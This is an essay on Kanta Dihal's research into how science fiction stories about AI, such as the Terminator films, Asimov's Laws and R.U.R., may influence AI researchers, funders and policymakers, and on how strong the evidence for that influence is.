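# Kanta Dihal on how science fiction shapes AI researchers, funders and policymakers

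## Kanta Dihal and the study of stories about AI

Kanta Dihal is a scholar of literature and science communication at Imperial College London who studies the stories people tell about intelligent machines. With colleagues at the University of Cambridge and the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, she argues that these stories affect what artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build, what funders support and how governments regulate AI. The most familiar examples come from science fiction, such as the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system sends humanoid machines to kill people.

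Dihal did most of this work with others, most often Stephen Cave, who headed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, when the work began. Some claims attributed to her are hers alone, some are hers and Cave's, and some come from a project team of seven.

### Career and books

Dihal trained in literature, taking undergraduate degrees in film and literary studies and in English, then a master's degree with a dissertation on science books for children. Her Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Stories of Quantum Physics* (2017), examines how writers have explained quantum physics to non-physicists since 1900, in fiction and popular science, for adults and for children. Physicists agree on the equations of quantum theory but disagree about what they describe, so lay readers meet several conflicting accounts of the same science. Dihal ends the abstract by claiming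 that the science shapes the stories and "the stories shape the science, too," and her later work on AI starts from the same idea.

After her doctorate, she spent five years at the Leverhulme Centre, first as a postdoctoral researcher and then as a senior one. She joined Imperial College London as a lecturer in March 2023. Her staff profile there, *Dr Kanta Dihal*, now lists her as Associate Professor in Science Communication and director of the master's course in that subject. She remains an Associate Fellow at Cambridge. She has also advised the House of Lords, the World Economic Forum, the G20 and the United Nations on portrayals of AI, so she has presented her argument to some of the institutions it concerns.

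Much of the research appears in two edited books. *AI Narratives* (2020), which Dihal edited with Cave and the Cambridge literary scholar Sarah Dillon, has sixteen chapters running from Homer to cyberpunk. Its editors limited it to the English-speaking West and that culture's classical and medieval sources. Dihal's own chapter is about robot uprisings and slavery. *Imagining AI* (Oxford University Press, 2023), which Cave and Dihal edited, covers more of the world, with chapters on the evil robot and the funny robot in Soviet science fiction, on Afrofuturism in Brazil and on Indigenous AI. It came out of Global AI Narratives, a project that Dihal led from 2018 to 2022. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Leverhulme Trust, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DeepMind Ethics & Society, a unit of the AI company that is now Google DeepMind, funded the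 project.

### The AI Narratives project

The earlier project, AI Narratives, grew out of a public consultation that the Royal Society held while preparing a report on machine learning (software that learns from examples). AI researchers and members of the public discussed the technology's risks and benefits, and questions raised there led the Society and the Leverhulme Centre to look at the stories behind people's views. The organisers suspected that the best-known stories had little to do with the state of the science, that too many were frightening, and that too narrow a group of people wrote them and appeared in them.

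Between May 2017 and May 2018 the project held four workshops in Cambridge and London, with more than 150 experts in all:

- On 16 May 2017 the participants asked which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. Dihal, then still at Oxford, was one of the speakers.
- On 30 May 2017 scientists and scholars who had lived through or studied the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change considered what AI could learn from them.
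- On 13 and 14 July 2017 the subject was how stories affect the development of AI. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and DeepMind.
- On 3 May 2018 the researchers tried out their findings on people who communicate about AI for a living, among them staff from the BBC, *The Economist* and a British government department.

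The result was the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, by Claire Craig, Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Sarah Dillon, Jessica Montgomery, Beth Singler and Lindsay Taylor. The Society released it on 11 December 2018.

Dihal and her six co-authors found that Western stories tend to give intelligent machines human bodies, and they offer several reasons. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings as looking like them. Fictional machines usually do human jobs. Film and television also need actors, and audiences easily sympathise with a robot played by an actor. The exceptions are distinguished but less influential. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (which the report dates to 1928, though it first appeared in 1909), humanity depends on a single vast system with no body, and in Iain M. Banks's *Culture*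 novels, benevolent machines called Minds run a whole society. The team also found that popular portrayals tend to be either extremely optimistic or melodramatically gloomy. One reason is that stories need conflict, and a perfect world provides little of it.

Stories about AI differ between countries, however. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat who is one of Japan's favourite fictional machines and a friend to the boy he lives with. This contrast was part of the case for the global project that followed.

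The report is limited as evidence because it records what participants presented and discussed, mainly about the English-speaking West and Britain in particular. The team stated that it was not a systematic review. Its general claim that stories have real-world effects rests on expert judgement and historical analogy with other technologies. The team listed a large survey of what AI researchers read and watch among the work still to do. Dillon went further in *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature on the project. She said that fiction had influenced science as much as the reverse, although nobody in the project had measured and compared the two influences.

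### What counts as an AI narrative

The project deliberately defines an AI narrative loosely, as any story or portrayal, fictional or not, of a machine that people credit with intelligence. The team defined intelligence with a phrase from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, "the sorts of things that minds can do". The machine may be a robot, an android, a clockwork figure or a cyborg (part human, part machine). The oldest known example under this definition is in Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, where the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices of their own. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955.

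Press coverage and advertising also count as stories about AI, mainly because of how the public learns about it. Few people know the technical details, so they rely on the products they use and on accounts of the future from films, newspapers and companies. These genres also borrow from each other. The Royal Society team observed that British news outlets habitually illustrate articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator. An advertisement for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa tells a domestic story about a wise machine and a helpless man, in which a mother sets up the device to coach the father before she leaves him alone with their child.

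Non-fiction can be less careful than fiction. In *AI Narratives*, Cave compares novels about mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer, with factual books that promote it. According to Leah Henrickson's (2020) review of the collection, Cave found that the factual books helped the idea win public support, while the novels treated it with more nuance. Henrickson would have liked the rest of the volume to pay more attention to non-fiction.

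The broad definition makes it harder to isolate the effect of science fiction. Suppose a minister grows nervous about AI after reading an article illustrated with a film still. The film, the picture editor's choice and the article itself may all have contributed, and the project groups them all under "AI narratives". Evidence that AI narratives affect policy therefore does not by itself show that novels and films do.

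A second term, "imaginary", comes from the social study of science and means a shared picture of a possible future that guides what people expect, want and plan. *The Terminator* is a narrative, while a widespread expectation that very capable machines will turn on their makers would be an imaginary if it were strong enough for people to plan around. Someone can hold that expectation without having seen the film, and many other stories may have contributed to it. *AI Narratives* describes narratives as parts of any such imaginary.

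### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal's best-known contribution is a scheme for sorting the stories. They presented it at the workshops and gave an early version in *Nature* in July 2018, in an essay titled *The automaton chronicles*. The full version is Cave and Dihal (2019), *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. From a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works they drew four hopes, each with a matching fear. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots*, explain how each hope goes wrong:

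| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI transforms medicine and people live far longer | Inhumanity: in stretching out their lives, people become more machine than human and lose their identity |
| Ease: machines do the work that people would rather not do | Obsolescence: machines put people out of work |
| Gratification: machines provide entertainment and company on demand | Alienation: people come to prefer machines to one another |
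| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: that power turns on the owners |

The hopes build on one another. A person with a long life wants it free of drudgery, then wants pleasant ways to fill the free time, and finally wants the means to defend all of this.

Control separates each hope from its fear. Dihal gave the reasoning in the summary of a Cambridge lecture. People want machines to do things that call for humanlike qualities, so they imagine machines that have those qualities. But a machine independent enough to fulfil the hope could also refuse. The qualities that make the machine attractive also make it dangerous, which is why Cave and Dihal call the hopeful stories unstable.

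Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", follows this path from dominance to uprising. A company on a remote island makes artificial workers from a synthetic living substance, and its manager, Domin, promises an age in which nobody will have to work. When human workers riot against their replacements, people arm the robots to put the riots down, and governments soon use robots as soldiers in their wars. So far, the robots have given their owners the power they wanted. But one of the company's scientists, urged on by Domin's wife, Helena, has secretly made some of the robots more like people. Because people have given them weapons and something close to a will, the robots are able to organise and kill every human being except one, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

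In her chapter of *AI Narratives*, Dihal treats the uprising story as a reflection of much older accounts of people used as tools, not as a forecast. She writes, in a passage that Henrickson quotes, that the story "is not about the technology itself". *R.U.R.* fits that reading well, since Čapek's word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour.

A machine's refusal to obey explains some of the pairs better than others. A robot army has to disobey before there can be an uprising, but obsolescence can happen when a machine does exactly what its owner wants and somebody else loses a job as a result. Alienation also arises when machines do what people want, because they do it so well. In these cases, control has to mean, more broadly, people's ability to steer what happens to them once the machines work as intended.

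Some evidence from outside the scheme supports its emphasis on control. Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles for the project and found that control, or its loss, recurs in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same concern in the Royal Society's consultation. The four pairs remain an interpretation of mostly Western, English-language material, but other scholars have found them useful. Sarah Baker's *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (2024) applies them to films such as *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*.

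Cave and Dihal sorted the stories in order to argue that people's ideas of what AI might do can influence how it is developed, deployed and regulated, even when those ideas are quite detached from the real technology.

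## Dihal's case: how stories reach researchers, funders and policymakers

Cave and Dihal argue that science fiction influences the researchers who build AI, the funders who pay for it and the policymakers who set its rules. A story would reach each group by a different route. The 2018 Royal Society report gives the fullest account of those routes, and Dihal adds to it in interviews.

Dihal also thinks stories matter more for AI than for other sciences. In *Break the Digital Monoculture*, a Digital Earth interview from her time at Cambridge, she calls narratives "disproportionately influential" on the use of AI because few scientific fields have such a long history in fiction. People had told stories about intelligent machines for nearly three thousand years before anyone could build one, so they already had expectations when the technology arrived.

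### Researchers

In the simplest case, a young person reads or watches science fiction, decides to work on AI, and takes from the story an idea of what a finished intelligent machine would be like. The Royal Society team listed five things that fiction might affect: a researcher's choice of career, direction of research, professional community, thinking about social and ethical questions, and way of explaining the work to outsiders. Interviews with AI researchers, presented at one of the project's workshops, suggested that fiction had a significant influence across these areas. The team also mentioned an unpublished study of the literary influences on Alan Turing's 1950 essay "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which proposed the Turing test.

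In the Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, Dihal describes the Silicon Valley workforce as "extremely homogenous" in gender, with few Black and Latino researchers, although more Asian men have joined it. She argues that many of these people picture someone exactly like themselves when they try to create an intelligent being.

Dihal gives a technical example in the Digital Earth interview. AI researchers have long measured progress with chess, complex board games, quizzes and video games, which she calls the hobbies of wealthy men. The researchers treated social interaction and care work, which people tend to think of as feminine, as irrelevant to intelligence. The choice of test matters because researchers work on what they can measure. But Dihal traces this bias to the history of intelligence testing, which psychologists used to rank people by race and sex.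 A group of similar engineers could have chosen chess without any influence from science fiction.

The Royal Society team suggested that biased stories might influence who chooses to work in AI. If so, stories that present AI as the business of a certain kind of man attract people who resemble him, and they go on to build and describe machines in their own likeness, reinforcing the pattern. Beth Singler, one of Dihal's co-authors, went further in the University of Cambridge feature on the project. She said that young white men write most of these stories for people like themselves, and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". The joint report says only that fiction may contribute to the field's lack of diversity.

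Dihal's most concrete evidence comes from humanoid robots. Robots in Western stories look like people, so the public expects real ones to as well, although factory robots look nothing like people. She told Digital Earth that some companies have built robots to match this expectation anyway. Her examples are Pepper, a greeting robot sold by SoftBank; ASIMO, a walking robot made by Honda; and Sophia, a talking robot with a lifelike face. She considers them gimmicks that attract YouTube views but do little useful work.

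Sophia is the best example of the three, because its maker, Hanson Robotics, describes it as "a human-crafted science fiction character" as well as a research platform. But engineers can have practical reasons for a human shape. Stairs, doors and tools fit human bodies, and companies testing humanoid robots in factories and warehouses give this as their reason. A robot's shape is therefore weak evidence of fiction's influence unless the designers also mention the fiction.

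### Funders

The argument about money has four steps:

1. Utopian stories lead people to expect more from AI than it can yet do.
2. Developers and communicators over-promise, which adds to the excitement and helps to create a hype bubble, a run of inflated expectations and spending.
3. Funders give a disproportionate amount of research money to the field that features in the stories, and other fields get less.
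4. The technology falls short, the bubble bursts, and the public loses confidence in the technology and in the people who promoted it.

Other sciences lose out during the boom, and AI research may also suffer afterwards. The Royal Society team observed that AI had been through waves of hype and disillusionment that affected research in the field. They did not trace any of those waves to particular stories, and scientists competing for grants have reason to over-promise even without the influence of fiction. The team offered the least evidence for the first step in the argument, which is the one that depends on fiction.

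The report discusses research funding but does not extend its argument to private investors in AI. It mentions private investment only once, in a case study of nuclear power. This is a large gap, since companies and their investors now pay for most of the work on advanced AI.

Dihal comes closest to discussing private funding when she criticises what she calls techno-solutionism, the idea that technology can solve any problem. In her Digital Earth interview, she describes a rich person, country or company that develops a technology and gives it to people who could not afford to build or buy it. The recipients then depend on the giver and owe the giver something, as colonies once did. Her criticism concerns what wealthy backers do with a technology and does not explain why investors fund AI companies.

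Some novelists have made that connection themselves. In interviews with the science magazine Nautilus, the British novelist Charles Stross called "the entire current AI bubble" a case of people taking science fiction too literally. He argues that some of the biggest technology companies have leaders who believe in a kind of secular religion centred on superhuman AI. The Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow pointed instead to market forecasts. He said that analysts announce that AI will be a market worth trillions of dollars, and any company that adds "AI" to a product's name can then claim a share of it. Such forecasts count as AI narratives under the project's broad definition, but people can believe them without having read any science fiction.

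### Policymakers

The Royal Society team described two ways stories can influence policymakers. Politicians may respond to a story because it resonates with the public, or it may influence the politicians themselves. A good technical briefing might correct ideas a minister has picked up from films, but the minister would still have to answer voters who are worried about killer robots.

Mistaken hopes and fears lead to different policy errors. If ministers expect AI to succeed on its own, they may not provide the regulation and market structures it needs. The industry might then grow slowly, and people would miss some of the benefits, or it might grow fast in ways that conflict with social values or end in a damaging crash. If ministers are frightened of AI, they may regulate so heavily that they stifle innovation, or spend time and money on rules for something that will never need them.

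Fear can also distract people from better questions. The team gives the examples of bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy and the reliability of digital infrastructure, which are all hard to turn into a gripping story. Similarly, a debate about work that focuses on robots replacing people one for one would miss the new kinds of business AI makes possible and its effects on particular tasks within a job.

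Dihal offers Japan as evidence that stories affect public attitudes. She told the Research Comms Podcast that people there worry less about AI taking jobs, and that a tradition of stories about friendly robots helps them accept robots as carers. But she also mentioned that Japan's population is ageing, which gives the country a practical need for such robots, and that unemployment caused by technology is a more urgent issue in India. Because the countries differ in so many ways, the comparison cannot show how much the stories contribute.

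The argument also depends on knowing which hopes and fears are false. In 2018 the Royal Society team wrote that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all, and therefore treated many fictional scenarios as distractions. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate implied. A policymaker who plans for very capable machines today may be responding to the technology, even if the plan resembles a film plot.

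### Nuclear power as a precedent

The project's best-developed precedent is nuclear power, the subject of a case study in the Royal Society report. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the mushroom cloud became the dominant image of nuclear technology, and it inspired both hope and fear.

In the hopeful account, the nuclear technology that had won the war would transform society by supplying a new source of energy. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Promises like this led people to expect quick results. Nuclear science made significant progress, but too slowly for those who had believed the hype, and this affected policy and investment decisions in both the public and private sectors. Decades later people were still quoting Strauss's promise as an example of an inflated claim. The team fears that AI will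 follow the same sequence.

The frightening account drew on the bomb and on invisible radiation. According to the team, it influenced how policymakers weighed the risks of nuclear energy and what regulations they wrote. Some participants thought the fear had been partly helpful, because it led nuclear researchers and operators to make safety part of their working culture. The team concluded that extreme fear can be useful if it makes people consider safety early, so Dihal and her co-authors do not treat every frightening story about AI as harmful.

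The precedent has two weaknesses. The case study mostly covers non-fiction, such as official promises and images of real explosions, so it provides little evidence about novels and films. The fear also had real causes, since atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and serious accidents followed at Windscale in 1957, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Engineers had good reason to be careful whatever stories they knew, and the team acknowledged that nuclear power has had far more destructive consequences than AI.

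Fiction may have influenced nuclear history too. The novelist David Brin told Nautilus that retired military officers credit works such as *Dr. Strangelove*, *Fail-Safe* and *WarGames* with prompting changes that helped prevent an accidental war. Brin's account is second-hand, but it is more relevant to Dihal's argument because it links named works to officials' decisions.

Genetically modified crops, another of the Royal Society team's cases, suggest a different reason for public hostility. Opponents worried about safety, but the crops also became a focus for objections to corporate control, globalisation and the legacy of colonialism. The team saw a parallel with AI, which a few powerful companies may also control. A government that blamed public suspicion of AI on robot films could miss objections to who owns the technology.

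### The Terminator, from cinema to newspaper

Dihal complained to Digital Earth that media stories about AI in Britain rely on very few references: "it's always the Terminator or Asimov's laws". The Royal Society team gives mainly economic reasons for why *Terminator*, which began with a 1984 film, has lasted so long.

Films are expensive, so studios prefer ideas that have already made money. The team quoted the director Lana Wachowski, who said that studios approve films "based on past movies" and that "originality cannot be economically modelled". Studios therefore kept making *Terminator* films, and a sixth was on its way when the report came out. Newspapers, whose income is threatened by digital technology, also look for headlines and pictures that are both familiar and sensational. Editors in a hurry choose from a small stock of images, such as a metal skeleton with red eyes.

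Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalled that when the institute began to talk about the subject, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The film portrays the danger as a machine with evil intentions, but Javorsky says real AI systems have no malevolence.

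Dihal told the Research Comms Podcast that a survey of the British public had found the three most influential films to be *The Terminator*, Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and *I, Robot*.

The argument is weakest at its last step, from the newspaper reader to a policy decision. The Royal Society team named no law or government decision that the Terminator had changed. Editors also usually pick the picture after someone has decided to write about AI safety, so the image may make the article more alarming without being the reason it was written.

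The team saw ways to use or change the pattern. Researchers can start with the Terminator because everyone recognises it, then explain why it is implausible and describe what AI can really do. A successful film that breaks with convention could give studios a new model to copy, and streaming services have made it easier for small productions to find a large audience.

### Asimov's Laws and the US Navy

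Isaac Asimov, the American science fiction writer, gave the robots in his stories three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law", which put the safety of humanity as a whole above the other three laws.

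In the University of Cambridge feature, Dihal said the Laws had become so familiar that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them, "which is slightly terrifying". She regards them as a way to generate plots, because Asimov would have had nothing to write about if they had always worked.

Dihal did not name the report. The closest match is *Autonomous Military Robotics*, by Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) of California Polytechnic State University, which runs to just over a hundred pages. The Navy's research office paid for the study. Lin, Bekey and Abney discuss Asimov's Laws over several pages as one possible way to program a robot to behave ethically, and reject them.

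Many of their objections come from Asimov's own plots. A robot can harm someone without knowing it, for example by serving a glass of contaminated water. A criminal can divide a crime among several robots: one places the dynamite, another attaches the cord and a third lights it, and none of them recognises the harm. The rule against inaction might make a robot intervene so often to prevent small risks that it never did its job. If programmers removed that rule, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence, see a civilian walk into the line of fire and do nothing.

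Lin and colleagues also consider later writers' attempts to repair the Laws and conclude that even a perfect version would be "simply inapplicable to the military context". Armed forces would probably order autonomous robots to use lethal force against people, which the First Law forbids.

If this is the report Dihal meant, it is poor evidence that the Navy mistook fiction for engineering advice. Lin and colleagues agree with her that the Laws fail, and they credit Asimov with showing it. The report does support a weaker claim, that a plot device from popular stories appeared in a study meant to inform military policy. Lin and colleagues included the Laws because they often come to mind when people discuss robot ethics. They also cite a film, *Stealth*, to illustrate the risk that a robot might rewrite its own goals. At least one press account went further and presented the study as a warning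 of dangers including a "Terminator"-style revolt.

Government Technology reported that later Navy-funded projects on robot behaviour also used approaches other than Asimov's Laws. The European Parliament, by contrast, invoked the Laws in a recommendation on robotics.

### Founders who cite science fiction

Technology founders would be strong examples for Dihal because they both direct research and raise money. But she names none in her Research Comms and Digital Earth interviews, and the Royal Society report doesn't include any either, so the evidence about them comes from other writers.

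Elon Musk is the best-documented case. In *These 3 science fiction authors inspired Elon Musk’s creation of SpaceX*, Berger (2023) draws on Walter Isaacson's biography to describe the books Musk read as a troubled teenager. One was Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, in which a self-aware computer joins a rebellion on the Moon. Isaacson connects the novel with Musk's later concern about whether AI will protect people or threaten them, which he had in mind when he helped found OpenAI in 2015. Musk has also written that Asimov's *Foundation* series and Zeroth Law were "fundamental to the creation of SpaceX".

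Several founders like Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after Banks's starships, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos also cites the novels, according to Nautilus. Boucher and McAvan (2026) write in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also said they read them.

Banks's popularity with this group complicates the project's emphasis on the most widespread stories. The Royal Society team regarded the *Culture* novels as an exception to the usual portrayals of AI. That is reasonable for the general public, but if a handful of founders make the biggest decisions, their favourite novels may matter more than films that millions of people have seen.

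People often link Zuckerberg with another novel, Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), because Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in it and Zuckerberg renamed Facebook "Meta" in 2021 to pursue a metaverse. So the novel supplied a name, and perhaps a goal. Nautilus credits *Snow Crash* with inspiring a different founder, Sergey Brin of Google.

Founders also use fiction to sell their plans. According to Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026), Musk told the US Secretary of War and senior Pentagon leaders in January 2026, "We want to make Star Trek real". He was talking about spaceships, not AI, but the speech shows how a founder could bring a story to a government with money to spend. It does not show that the Pentagon paid for anything because of *Star Trek*.

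Novelists disagree about how much science fiction influences founders. Stross thinks the influence is real and dangerous, and argues in an essay for Scientific American that people have mistaken dystopian novels for instruction manuals. N. K. Jemisin, the American author of *The Fifth Season*, told Nautilus that founders only claim to be influenced because "it makes them seem smart", and that those who do harm would have done it without a book to blame. Founders' own testimony cannot settle the matter, because a founder who only wanted to sound inspired by a novel would say the same thing as one who was. Better evidence would be records from before a decision, such as letters or early plans, that show a founder using a story to choose between real alternatives.

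## What the evidence shows about fiction's influence

A story can change what someone decides, or it can give them words to explain a decision they would have made anyway. An engineer who nicknames a robot after one in *Star Wars* may have copied the film's design, or may have chosen the name only after finishing the machine. Dihal's argument depends on cases where the story came first and made a difference, and most of the available studies were not designed to find them.

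The Royal Society team drew on workshop discussions and did not claim to have settled the question. They called for a large survey of AI researchers and detailed case studies of individual researchers. Eight years later, nobody appears to have published such a survey.

### What researchers say about their reading

The closest substitute is a pilot study by Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, *What AI researchers read*. They interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. They found that literature played a role in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining the societies the research might lead to.

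In *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022), one researcher named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics. Another, who works on network technology, said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface but did not give them their research ideas. A major British AI centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a signal that she ought to read their work. Some influences came from outside science fiction. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of how people behave.

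The *Neuromancer* case, in which the novel altered a design choice in an existing project, is a good guide to the size of effect to expect. Dillon writes that claims of direct influence "are actually very rare" and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in a story, as people often say. In her better example, a Clarke novel led Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying unsuccessfully to realise its space elevator.

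Twenty interviews in one country cannot show how common this influence is. The researchers interviewed were also explaining their own pasts, and Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard had no comparison group of people who read the same books but went into other fields. The pilot does not independently confirm the 2018 report either, because the Royal Society team was citing an early presentation of the same research when it called the influence of science fiction "significant and distributed".

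Astronomers have been surveyed about science fiction's influence on them, but AI lacks a similar survey. *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations* (Stanway, 2022) reports responses to a poster at the UK's National Astronomy Meeting. People placed a sticker on a chart with one axis from "loathe" to "love" of science fiction and the other from "indifferent" to "influenced". Of 239 responses, 93% showed an interest in science fiction and 69% reported an influence on their life or career. The poster was unsupervised, and it probably attracted fans because it was about science fiction. But even if everyone who ignored it was uninfluenced, the 164 who reported an influence would make up about a quarter of the 643 people who attended in person.

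In an earlier poll that Stanway ran in her own department, however, several colleagues said that the Moon landings or factual television had mattered more to them than fiction. Some had loved science before they discovered science fiction, so their interest in science led to both their career and their enjoyment of the genre. Stanway also cites a survey of 575 science enthusiasts who follow *Doctor Who*, in which at least three quarters of those who answered said the series had no effect on their career or education. The results vary a great deal with who is asked and how, so the astronomers' 69% cannot safely be applied to AI.

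The largest recent survey of AI researchers had other aims but offers indirect evidence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, about 3% of respondents named existential risk, the danger of AI destroying humanity or permanently crippling it. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). If films about machine uprisings determined researchers' fears, existential risk should have been a more common answer. This is a rough test, because respondents could worry about an uprising without ranking it first, and another 4% named alignment and control.

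Fiction gave one respondent the language to describe a worry about AI, but not the worry itself. This person wrote that they were concerned about people deploying much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a rogue machine like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or Skynet, the one in *The Terminator*.

### Traces in papers and patents

Published papers provide a record of references to science fiction that does not depend on anyone's memory. For *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. They looked for six spellings of "science fiction" and found them in 83 papers, or 1.4%. In 31 of these the mention was trivial, such as a participant liking science fiction books or a film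 recommendation system listing it as a genre. Of the remaining 52 papers, 21 named a particular work or author.

Even the relevant mentions of science fiction vary in how strongly they show its influence. One 2009 paper on conflict between people and software agents takes its title from HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut, but the reference is only decorative. Another paper suggests that designers could take hand gestures for controlling computers from science fiction films, because film-makers have to invent controls that an audience understands at once. A team that followed this advice would put something from a film into a working product.

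Jordan (2019), in *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, extended the search to the digital library of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The search returned 1,647 publications, and Jordan coded a random sample of 500. Science fiction was a niche topic that appeared mainly in opinion pieces, most often as a source of inspiration. Familiar names recurred, including Asimov, Clarke, *Star Trek* and HAL.

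These counts probably miss a good deal of fiction's influence. Scientists cite technical work and seldom mention the fiction they read as teenagers, and the search would miss a paper that names HAL without using the words "science fiction". Still, the low counts suggest that researchers rarely cite fiction when making the case for their computing research.

Word choice is weaker evidence than citation. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) asserts that fictional portrayals influence how developers imagine the technology they are creating, and criticises people for describing it in magical or superhuman terms. One example is a paper on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that its makers called "superhuman". But AlphaZero did play better than any human, so they may simply have been describing its performance.

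A story that describes a technology before it exists is weak evidence that fiction influenced the inventor, since inventors often arrive at the same idea without having read the story. The American editor Hugo Gernsback described something very like radar in 1911, but Robert Watson-Watt, who developed it in Britain, had not read him.

*Consumers' reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development* (Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues, 2024) examined Twitter activity and patents related to the technologies shown in *Black Mirror*, the British television series about near-future inventions, around the first broadcast of each episode. In most cases, online engagement with the technology changed significantly after the broadcast. The average number of related patents filed per day also changed significantly, but only in a subset of cases.

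Of the evidence here, the study by Messeni Petruzzelli and colleagues comes closest to a before-and-after test, and it found an effect in some cases. They suggest a different mechanism from the one Dihal describes, in which firms learn from viewers' reactions to the series whether people might want a product that does not exist yet. Patent applications take time to prepare, so some of the filings may have come from work already under way. A product launch or a news story could also have affected both the tweets and the patents.

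### What the British public told the "Scary Robots" survey

There is better data on the public, though not on causes. Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people through an online panel that the research agency GfK managed for the BBC, and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. They asked the 85% who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing things like learning or deciding, and 25% mentioned robots. Respondents then used ten-point scales to rate their feelings about eight statements, one for each of the four hopes and four fears, and how likely they thought each was. The percentages below count only the three most extreme scores at either end of each scale.

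| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Two of the supposed hopes, dominance and gratification, worried more people than they excited. Cave and colleagues take this as support for their view that the hopeful stories are unstable. They admit that the wording makes one comparison less clear, because the statement for obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, and so overlapped with alienation.

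The survey shows that nearly half the public had heard of the idea of an uprising and that three in ten thought it likely. It does not show where they heard of it, because the question covered "the media or in conversation", which could mean anything from *The Terminator* to a chat at work. One result also counts against newspapers as the source. Tabloids use Terminator pictures heavily, yet people in the lower social grades were less likely to have heard of the uprising than those in the higher ones (38.7% against 47.1%), which surprised Cave and colleagues.

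Dihal's podcast remark about the three films that most influenced the British public looks doubtful beside these figures, and the published paper is a better guide. If she meant this survey, she was relying on only 14 people who mentioned fiction when describing AI. Six of them named *A.I.*, two *The Terminator*, two *Star Trek*, one *I, Robot* and one *Star Wars*. Respondents were also asked what AI is, not which films had influenced them. Cave and colleagues wrote that the sample was too small for valid conclusions, and recommended asking people directly which stories had given them their ideas.

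### Japan and the friendly robot

Dihal's comparison with Japan offers a way around the problem because Japanese stories about AI are different. The Royal Society team wrote that Japanese fiction also gives AI a body, but presents it less often as a slave or servant and more often as a friend or tool. Besides Doraemon, they cite Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. They also cite Tetsujin-28, a robot from a 1956 comic that is operated by remote control and has no will of its own, so it cannot rebel as the robots in *R.U.R.* do.

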